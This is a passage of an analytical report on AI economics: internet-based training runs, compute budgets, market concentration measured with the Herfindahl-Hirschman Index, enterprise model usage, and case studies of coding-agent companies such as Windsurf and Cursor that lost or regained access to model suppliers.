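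The table compares the main training runs done over the internet with two models of similar size that developers trained in ordinary data centers. LLM360 K2 is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. MMLU is the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and random guessing on it scores 25%. The operation counts assume the usual six operations per weight per token.

| Model | Where it trained | Weights | Tokens | Operations | MMLU |
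|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

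Covenant-72B used about as much compute as LLM360 K2 and performed about as well, scoring slightly better on MMLU and slightly worse on some common-sense tests. The two models were trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but training over the internet evidently hurt performance only modestly, if at all. Matching Llama 2 is a much smaller achievement in 2026 than in 2023, when Meta released it.

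Consilience did no better than guessing. Nous Research stopped that run after concluding that it had proved the method. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research announced a move "from provability to performance" with several new models.

Participants in these training runs used data-center chips rather than hobbyist hardware. Each one in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece, and INTELLECT-1 ran on at most 112 H100s at 14 sites. DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each participant only some of the model's layers, so that gaming cards can take part. Using this method, it has trained a model of 7.5 billion weights with volunteers.

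Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better, because most of the work is generating answers, and a participant can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate answers for INTELLECT-2, which it made by further training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Nous Research post-trained its Hermes 4.3 model twice, once in a data center and once across 24 sites on the internet. The internet run remained stable throughout. But Prime Intellect went back to a single data center for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2.

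### How far pooling can go

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, in mid-2031. Covenant-72B, which finished training a few months later, still used on the order of 10²³ operations. To stay on trend, an internet run of about 10²⁵ operations would have to be completed by March 2027.

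Epoch AI expects finding enough chips to be a bigger obstacle to training models over the internet than slow connections. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took to train. Bitcoin's machines cost about $30 billion, and AI hardware worth that much could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, large enough for the frontier of late 2025. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could grow for another three to six years but is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

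The Bitcoin comparison seems too generous. Bitcoin machines can do almost nothing except mine, whereas the owner of an AI chip can rent it to a lab, so a training network would have to pay more than the labs do.

Adding participants also wastes some of their compute. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If the same loss recurs with each further eightfold increase, a run with *N* participants needs

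1.5^(log₈ *N*)

times as much compute as a run in one place, or about six times as much with 10,000 participants. *SPICE* (2026) reports progress on this. When connections are slow, it works better for each participant to exchange fewer weights with more of the others, and quality then drops less as the number of participants grows. Such advances help the large companies too, since they can use the same methods to join several of their own data centers into one training run.

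For now, a small team does better with one generous donor. Marin, an open project at the nonprofit Open Athena, had ten full-time staff when it began training a model of 535 billion weights in August 2026, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The model uses 23 billion weights per token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is five times as much compute as Covenant-72B took and slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. The foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, donated the compute. Pre-training was due to end on 1 December, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin publishes its code, data and training records as it goes, so others can learn from the run, but very few teams will get such a gift.

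### What three budgets buy

The estimates below use K3's list price for output tokens and the same assumptions, including $2 per chip-hour, that gave $4.4 million for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Each row shows what the whole sum would buy if spent on only one thing.

| Budget | K3 output tokens | Rented chip-hours | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 67 million | 500 | 7 × 10²⁰ |
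| $100,000 | 6.7 billion | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² |
| $100 million | 6.7 trillion | 50 million | 7 × 10²⁵ |

With $1,000, an individual can use a nearly leading model for serious work but cannot buy the hardware to run one. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The same money would almost cover repeating DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, if someone else supplied the worked examples. Training from scratch on this budget would produce only a very weak model.

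A small firm with $100,000 could rent the 24 chips that K3 needs for nearly three months, or a single eight-chip server for more than eight months. It could also adapt open models to its own work many times over. If it trained a model from scratch, it could afford about as much compute as INTELLECT-1 used. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score around 98 on its capabilities index, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, so training from scratch makes little commercial sense.

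That could change as training methods improve, but when is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, two years of progress would have cut the cost of training a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 from $4.4 million to about $120,000. If methods suited to small runs improve only 1.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, training that model would still cost about $2 million.

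A company or government with $100 million could become a real developer, though one well behind the leaders. The money could buy over 20 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final run, but most of it would go to experiments. If final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of the budget, as they did at OpenAI and MiniMax, the main model would get two to five times V3's compute. MiniMax's entire research compute bill was $141 million, so $100 million is about the smallest budget with which a lab has recently kept up with the followers. It would cover only about a fifth of one frontier training run. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend $100 million on compute in less than a day.

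## Which models developers and companies use

For the same money, a buyer can get several times as much work from a slightly weaker open model as from the best closed one. Figures on what buyers choose differ widely because they measure different things. By one widely repeated estimate, three American companies received 88% of what US companies spent on AI in late 2025. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the tokens that passed through a single routing service in July 2026.

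### An index of concentration

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*²

Four firms with 25% each give an index of 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one firm has 70% and three have 10% each, the index is 4,900 + 300 = 5,200. The second market scores higher because squaring gives the largest firm more weight. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is four in the first market and about 1.9 in the second. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

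Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this index to every step in the supply of AI. Counting the frontier models each developer released in 2025 gives a score of about 490, roughly what 20 developers would score if each released the same number of models. By country, the score was 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, because nearly all the models come from the United States and China.

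The 2026 score is provisional and covers only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries would produce exactly that score, and moving three models from the first country to the second would lower it to about 4,700. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives a score of a little over 4,000. These counts also give a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as Claude or GPT, and a list of 164 "frontier" models in one year must include many that were well behind the leaders.

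The same problem affects simple counts of competitors. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of language-model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. The index would be about 213 if the 47 developers were equal in size, but the OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic". It also finds strong competition for the lead. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price has grown from two to eight in three years, and most hold such a position for only a few months. The counts are good evidence that developers can enter the market, but they don't measure market shares, and the OECD acknowledges that data on shares are hard to obtain.

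### Where the 88% comes from

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) warns that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' production API use, meaning paid access to models from within working software. Its author uses the figure to argue for open weights and works at Reflection, which signed an open letter supporting them. The article credits the estimate to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic.

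Menlo's figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025). In November 2025 they surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies already using it, and asked what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. They weighted the answers by the scale of each company's application and compared the results with published finances where they could. This gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together. They call the total "usage", but say in a footnote that the shares approximate dollars spent, so the 88% is an estimate of spending based on what people said about their workloads.

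When a source gives only the largest shares, the sum of their squares is the lowest the index could be. Here that minimum is 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, well above the official threshold.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of executives at 100 very large companies, found instead that OpenAI received the largest share of their spending on models, about 56%. Wang, Kahl and Xu work at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, so each investor's survey put a company it had invested in first. The results may also differ because this survey left out startups that make AI coding tools, and Anthropic is strongest in coding. Neither survey used a random sample, and neither settles which company leads. But both found the same three closed labs in front, which is harder to attribute to the investors' interests.

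The companies' ranking has also changed, while concentration has not. Menlo estimated that in 2023 OpenAI had a 50% share, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives a concentration index of at least 2,693. Two years later that minimum was almost the same, although OpenAI had lost nearly half its share and Anthropic had overtaken it.

The 88% figure is from an earlier year, when companies spent $37 billion on generative AI by Menlo's count. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts spending on enterprise AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times as much. Most of today's spending therefore began after the survey, so the shares could have shifted a good deal.

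### Tokens and dollars

When Menlo ran its survey, closed models were well ahead on OpenRouter too, but OpenRouter's figures changed greatly over the next eight months. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average. Their data ran from May to September 2025, according to MIT Sloan. *State of AI* reports that open-weight models handled about a third of tokens by the end of 2025, and that Chinese open-weight models had averaged 13% over the previous 12 months. In July 2026, Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of tokens and American developers' models handled 33%. In August, eight of the ten models with the most tokens were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla.

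The larger part of the conflict comes from counting tokens in one case and dollars in the other. Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost six times as much per token on average. With 80% of the tokens, their share of revenue should have been

80 × 6 / (80 × 6 + 20 × 1) = 96%

which is almost exactly what MIT Sloan reports. If the price ratio were still six, a 66% share of tokens would bring the Chinese models only

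66 × 1 / (66 × 1 + 34 × 6) = 24%

of the revenue. This is rough, since it treats all the other tokens as coming from closed models and prices have moved since 2025.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service and publishes both measures for the same traffic. The figures below are for July 2026 and come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The open-weight row covers only four Chinese labs (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so it leaves out some open models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

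| | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% | 65% |
| Four open-weight labs | 36% | 9% |
| All others | 34% | 26% |

The four largest developers' token shares alone give a concentration index of about 1,800, right at the official threshold. Anthropic's share of spending alone gives more than 4,200. Vercel values every request at list price, so discounts for large customers could change the spending figure somewhat, but not enough to bring it down to 1,800.

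Spending is more useful for judging whether closed labs can pay for their next models. Token counts better reflect how much work each model does, but only roughly, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same job.

### What each dataset leaves out

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the inference market. More than half of its use comes from outside the United States. Nagle told MIT Sloan that because OpenRouter is designed for switching between models, it attracts customers who are unusually willing to try open ones. A bank that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through its usual cloud provider, without sending any tokens through OpenRouter.

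Each of the main sources has blind spots of this kind.

| Source | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | US companies' spending on model APIs, estimated from a survey | Subscriptions, companies outside the US |
| Wang and colleagues | Spending reported by 100 very large companies | Smaller companies, AI coding startups |
| OpenRouter | Tokens from customers who route requests through it | Direct accounts, subscriptions, self-hosted models |
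| Vercel | Tokens and list-price spending on its gateway | The same, plus discounts and some open models |

The 88% leaves out a large amount of spending on subscriptions. It covers only payments for model APIs, which Menlo puts at $12.5 billion of the $37 billion spent in 2025, or about a third. Menlo counts products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot as applications.

Self-hosting is even harder to track. A company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers pays no lab and sends no tokens through a router. Open models can also be hidden inside other products. Tully and colleagues cite reports that the coding tool Cursor's in-house model was built on Qwen. If so, a company that uses Cursor could depend on Chinese weights without listing a Chinese model in any survey.

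Counting subscriptions would raise the closed labs' share of use, and counting self-hosting would raise the open models' share. Nobody has measured both well enough to say which effect is larger. But subscriptions bring the closed labs billions of dollars, while self-hosting brings the developers of open models nothing, so the closed labs' share of all the money spent on models is probably higher than data from the routing services suggests.

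### How many teams run open-weight models

Estimates of open-model use range from most developers to a small minority of firms. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. The last three shares add up to 100%, so the figures describe developers who already use some model. Mozilla promotes open models, but the survey found that they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

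The obstacles developers reported suggest why. The most common were infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and difficult deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla also reports that larger companies get closed models into production more often than small ones do, but are no better at doing so with open models. It concludes that the problem is a lack of good tools rather than money. That is plausible, though large companies may also have stricter security rules or less reason to economise.

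Companies appear to use open models much less. Menlo estimated that open models had 11% of enterprise use in late 2025, down from 19% a year earlier, and that Chinese models had 1%. Fortune (2026) reports more recent data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and can see what its customers buy. Of the businesses in its data that spent money on AI, 6.1% paid a platform that serves open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's data cover over 70,000 US businesses but lean towards technology firms and miss many large enterprises (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*).

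The 6.1% figure underestimates how many businesses run open models because it leaves out those that host the models themselves or rent them from a general cloud provider. The 79% figure is too high for production use because it includes developers who are only experimenting. The share of businesses with an open model in production must be between the two, and for large American companies it is probably much closer to 6.1%.

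### For which tasks, and beside what

On Vercel's gateway, the share of personal-assistant tokens handled by DeepSeek's open models more than tripled in July 2026, while Google's share fell by more than half. DeepSeek also handled nearly a third of the tokens used for coding, but Anthropic still received more than 80% of the spending on coding. Developers apparently use a cheap model for most routine work and pay for Claude when a job is difficult. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the first open models on the gateway to be used for a meaningful amount of the expensive work, mostly long agent tasks.

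Most of this use is in addition to closed models. Half of Mozilla's developers use both kinds, and 81% of the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed were testing or using at least three model families. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that its customers' high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. Anthropic's share of Vercel's tokens fell by two percentage points in July, but total volume rose by 59%, so Anthropic's volume still grew by nearly half.

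Open models are replacing closed ones among low-priced models. Google's share on Vercel's gateway fell from 24% to 10.7% that month, which means its volume fell by about 29% even as the total grew. Most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek. Changing models on the gateway takes one line of code, and three quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix in one month.

Nagle and Yue think that customers use open models far too little. They found many customers paying for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks, and estimated that switching would have saved the whole market $24.8 billion in 2025. That estimate is probably too high, because open models do worse on private tests than on the public ones developers can prepare for, so some of the higher-scoring models may not have been better at the customer's actual work. Nagle and Yue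 note that they can't tell how much of the preference for closed models comes from the difficulty of switching, and how much from trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models. OpenRouter's customers moved to open models in large numbers over the following year, which suggests that some had just been slow to switch.

### Concentration by layer

Akimitsu argues that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the wrong end of the industry, because models and cloud services score much lower on the index than the chip supply chain does. In the table below, the figures marked "at least" and the figure for Vercel's tokens are sums of the squares of the largest shares reported by Menlo, Vercel, Akimitsu and Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. The other figures come from Akimitsu.

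| Layer | Measure | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent platforms | Main platform at 162 enterprises, August 2026 | At least 1,770 |
| Models | Models released per developer, 2025 | About 490 |
| Models | OpenRouter tokens, July 2026 | 1,149 |
| Models | Vercel tokens, July 2026 | About 1,800 |
| Models | US enterprise API spending, late 2025 | At least 2,770 |
| Models | Vercel spending, July 2026 | At least 4,200 |
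| Cloud | Revenue, 2025 | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Market shares, 2025 | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market shares, 2025 | 4,174 |
| AI chips | Largest firm's 86% share | At least 7,400 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC's 90% share | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing leading-edge chips | ASML, the only maker | 10,000 |

Akimitsu's argument is convincing on the chip supply chain, which is highly concentrated at every step in the table and close to a monopoly at each of the last few. The claim that the model layer is competitive is much weaker, because it depends on counting releases or OpenRouter's tokens. Measured by spending, the model layer is highly concentrated, more so than cloud services.

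The cloud figure may also understate how concentrated AI computing is. Three companies hold 63% of the market, but that is a share of revenue from all kinds of cloud computing, and ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. The OECD cites a 74% share for the top three in 2023, but the two figures come from different sources, so they are not good evidence that the share has fallen.

Agent platforms, the software on which companies build and manage agents, probably score above the threshold too, since their minimum score of 1,770 counts only the three largest. Marshall reports that 33% of the enterprises surveyed mainly used OpenAI's platform, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. Anthropic receives the most spending on models, so its low share here suggests that many firms buy Claude but build their agents on another company's platform. AI applications look more open to newcomers. Menlo estimated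 that startups took 63% of application revenue in 2025, although Wang and colleagues found that very large companies still mostly used Microsoft's products for chat and coding.

Companies at different layers can have similarly high concentration scores but different power over their customers. Anthropic receives 65% of spending on Vercel, but those customers can switch to another model the same day, while chipmakers that need ASML's most advanced machines have no other supplier.

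## Cases: agent builders who depend on model owners

A developer on a routing service can change models in a day, but a company whose whole product is an agent has more at stake when a model disappears or its price changes. Such a company controls its software, its customer relationships and whatever data customers let it keep. It decides which tools the agent may use and when a person checks the work. But it rents the model, and the contract may let the model's owner raise the price, limit usage or cut off access.

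Most of the well-documented disputes involve coding agents. The companies that build these agents buy a lot of model usage, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding agents of their own.

### Windsurf loses Claude for six weeks

Windsurf made a code editor with a built-in agent. In early June 2025, Anthropic gave the company less than a week's notice that it was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf also lacked direct access to the newer Claude 4 models, while rivals such as Cursor had it, according to The American Bazaar.

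Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of compute. The two reasons are compatible, since a supplier that can't serve everybody will first drop a customer about to join a competitor.

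Windsurf's response is now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf had some Claude capacity through other hosting companies, but not enough, so it removed the Claude 3 models for free users unless they supplied their own API key, which bills usage to their own Anthropic account. It also discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to attract users to it. Windsurf insisted that its value lay in its interface, its grasp of a customer's existing code and its links to corporate systems, and that "it is not hard to build a model wrapper". But it also said that it had been willing to keep paying for Claude and wanted to keep recommending it, so the model evidently mattered a good deal.

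OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through and Windsurf's founder went to Google, as *Why Cursor’s CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won’t crush his startup* recounts. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, then bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf's product had hardly changed in six weeks, so Anthropic seems to have objected to the expected buyer.

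### Flat-rate plans and other people's agents

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that can work around the clock. Many people connected it to their Claude subscriptions, which cost a fixed amount each month. Anthropic stopped covering this use on 4 April 2026, telling subscribers by email that such tools would now "draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription" (*Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition*, 2026). Subscribers could buy that extra usage or pay by the token with an API key. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

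Anthropic said that it lacked the capacity and had to put its own products first. Flat rates do suit agents poorly. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month, 95 of them use $5 worth of computing each, and the other five run agents that use $500 worth each. The plan brings in $2,000 and costs $2,975, of which $2,500 goes to serving the five agent users.

The change was expensive for those customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the increase at up to 50 times what some had paid before. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* describes the charges its writer faced, $25 to $50 a day or $750 to $1,500 a month, as unacceptable. Google may have been stricter. Users complained on its developer forum that it had disabled their Gemini accounts after they used OpenClaw, though these are only the users' own reports.

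Anyone could still use Claude by paying by the token. But Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, was still covered by the subscription, and Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* reports that outside developers need Anthropic's approval to offer Claude subscription logins in their products. An independent toolmaker therefore pays by the token and competes with a supplier that charges a flat fee. If a programmer uses $300 worth of tokens at list price and the lab's own plan costs $200, the toolmaker has to charge more than the lab or lose at least $100. In this situation, which economists call a margin squeeze, the lab can still make money if serving the customer costs it less than $200.

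### Cursor's growing bill

Cursor met the same problem on a much larger scale. Anysphere, founded in San Francisco in 2022, sold the coding tool, which worked with models from several labs. Its recurring revenue rose from $100 million a year in early 2025 to over $2 billion in early 2026, according to Techzine (2026). Its payments to model owners rose too. Dotan (2025), in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*, describes "huge Anthropic bills". In July 2025 Cursor stopped covering all model use with a fixed subscription and began passing the labs' charges on to users, some of whom got large, unexpected bills. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that people who once asked quick questions were now giving the tool hours of work.

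By then Cursor was competing with its suppliers. Anthropic had made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. Amplifying reports that Claude Code's sales were running at over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, and that this growth prompted a push inside Cursor to build its own models. OpenAI was an early investor in Anysphere, Cursor's maker, and had once tried to buy it.

A tool with that many users is also valuable to a lab. Palazzolo's *The Power of Defaults* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google courting the makers of popular applications, and Truell appeared in OpenAI's launch broadcast for GPT-5. This attention did little to lower Cursor's costs, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their prices steady.

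### A model of its own, on a downloaded base

In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model it made by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible starting models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a program's state and how efficiently they would run.

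Cursor first continued the model's pre-training, mostly on code. To check that this was worth the cost, it trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of the same pre-training, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pre-training earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning.

Cursor then trained Composer with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times in a copy of Cursor's working environment, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Training rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice. It penalized long answers, most heavily on easy tasks, so the model learned to be quick where it could. On long jobs, Composer summarized its progress and continued from the summaries. The reward for the finished job also applied to these summaries, so the model learned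 which details it would need later.

Cursor could do this well because it knew what programmers ask for. Its test, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code and has a 390-character description, compared with 7 to 10 lines and more than 1,000 characters in two popular public tests. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 63.9, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The comparison somewhat favors Composer because Cursor designed the test and trained the model on similar work.

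Cursor did not confirm that it had used Kimi until users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks, which hosts open models. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute, so Cursor's own training took about three times as much as Moonshot's. Adapting a downloaded model to this standard is well beyond a typical agent deployer's budget.

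Composer 2.5 followed in May, trained on the same base with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* gives its standard price as $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a sixth of Kimi K3's list price. Cursor could now do much of its work with a cheap model that no supplier could withdraw. Among these cases, this is the strongest evidence that open weights can make a deployer less dependent on model owners.

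When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it also said it was training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. It needed SpaceX's data center to do this.

### From customer to subsidiary

SpaceX had been supplying Cursor with training compute since April 2026 and held an option to buy the company for $60 billion when it agreed to the purchase in June. The all-stock deal closed on 14 August. Between then and the end of September, Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue, an annual rate of roughly $4.6 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports an accounting price of $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on employees staying.

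Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and that the notice it gave was the longest the contract provided. Until then, Cursor would get no new OpenAI models, including the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

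The notice did not mention competition, but OpenAI's Codex competes directly with Cursor, and IDC (2026) judged that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex. OpenAI had both a documented grievance and a commercial motive, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each influenced the decision.

Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. But Gear Live (2026) also quotes him as saying that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, but according to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026), several convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies.

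Cursor's customers had little legal protection. European rules give cloud customers the right to change providers on two months' notice, but *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the rules don't help customers whose provider withdraws. Nobody has yet ruled on whether the rules cover model APIs.

Anthropic, by contrast, promised more compute for Claude in Cursor, even though Cursor now belonged to a competitor and Anthropic had earlier cut off Windsurf over a rumoured sale to one. In January it had also blocked xAI's engineers from using Claude, which they accessed through Cursor, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). Anthropic was renting chips from SpaceX, and State of AI and IDC both suspect that this influenced the decision. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not given its reasons, and the revenue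 alone could explain the decision, since Claude was the most heavily used model family in Cursor.

OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" and kept its agent software and other companies' models. OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement on 2 December. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and the agreement has stronger protections around how OpenAI's models and their outputs are used. The companies have not published the details. Limits on using outputs for training would address OpenAI's complaint about xAI and make it harder for SpaceX to learn from a rival's model through its own product.

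Cursor's users therefore never lost access to the OpenAI models they already had. They can still choose among models, but since August one of the competing model owners has decided which models Cursor offers.

### Shared standards and small teams

Some of a deployer's work is becoming easier to move between models. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Under the protocol, a company writes a small program, called a server, that lists the tools it offers and the inputs each one needs. Any compatible agent can read the list and send requests in the same format. Connecting four agents to 30 tools could take 4 × 30 = 120 pieces of software without a shared format, but takes 4 + 30 = 34 with one.

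A deployer that changes models can therefore keep its connections to databases and calendars. The protocol doesn't make prompts written for one model work with another, and it doesn't entitle anyone to buy a model at a particular price.

An agent may also need permission from the services it uses. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. Changing models would not give Perplexity access to Amazon's store.

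People who expect AI to spread often point to small teams with very large sales. Cursor was not tiny, but with about 700 employees and $2.6 billion in yearly revenue, it took in $3.7 million per employee. That revenue includes money that goes to the model owners. If ten people sell $50 million of agent services a year and pay $40 million of it for models, their revenue is $5 million per person, but a 25% rise in model prices would take the remaining $10 million unless they could pass the increase on to customers or switch models.

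### How much these cases can prove

These cases can't show how often deployers lose access, because routine renewals don't make the news. They do show that a model owner can withdraw access at a few days' notice if the contract allows it, and that a change of ownership is a likely trigger. Nearly all the cases come from coding, where labs compete most directly with their customers. A company whose agent sorts invoices is probably less likely to lose access in a dispute with its supplier, though a change in prices could hurt it just as much.

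None of the deployers in these cases shut down. Windsurf regained access to Claude, and Cursor kept all its model suppliers. But companies that shut down after a price rise rarely leave a public record, so these cases may make depending on a model owner look safer than it is.

Cursor's sale is also ambiguous. It suggests concentration, because a company that needed enormous compute to stop depending on its suppliers was bought by another platform owner. But its owners may equally have sold because $60 billion was an excellent price, and investors would have been unlikely to value the company so highly if it could only resell other companies' models.

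SemiAnalysis argues that customers now judge a model and its agent software as one product, which favors labs that develop the two together. Composer shows that a deployer can do this too, if it can pay for the training. Most deployers can't, but they can rent open models, and demand for these is large. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks alone was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

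Having several suppliers protects a deployer only from problems that affect one of them at a time. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access to both (Martin, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, 2026). A foreign firm that divided its work among three American labs would still be exposed to orders from one government. Suppliers can also depend on the same company for computing power. Reflection, an American startup that works on open models, rents from SpaceX, as Anthropic does. Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months (Axios, *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*, 2026).

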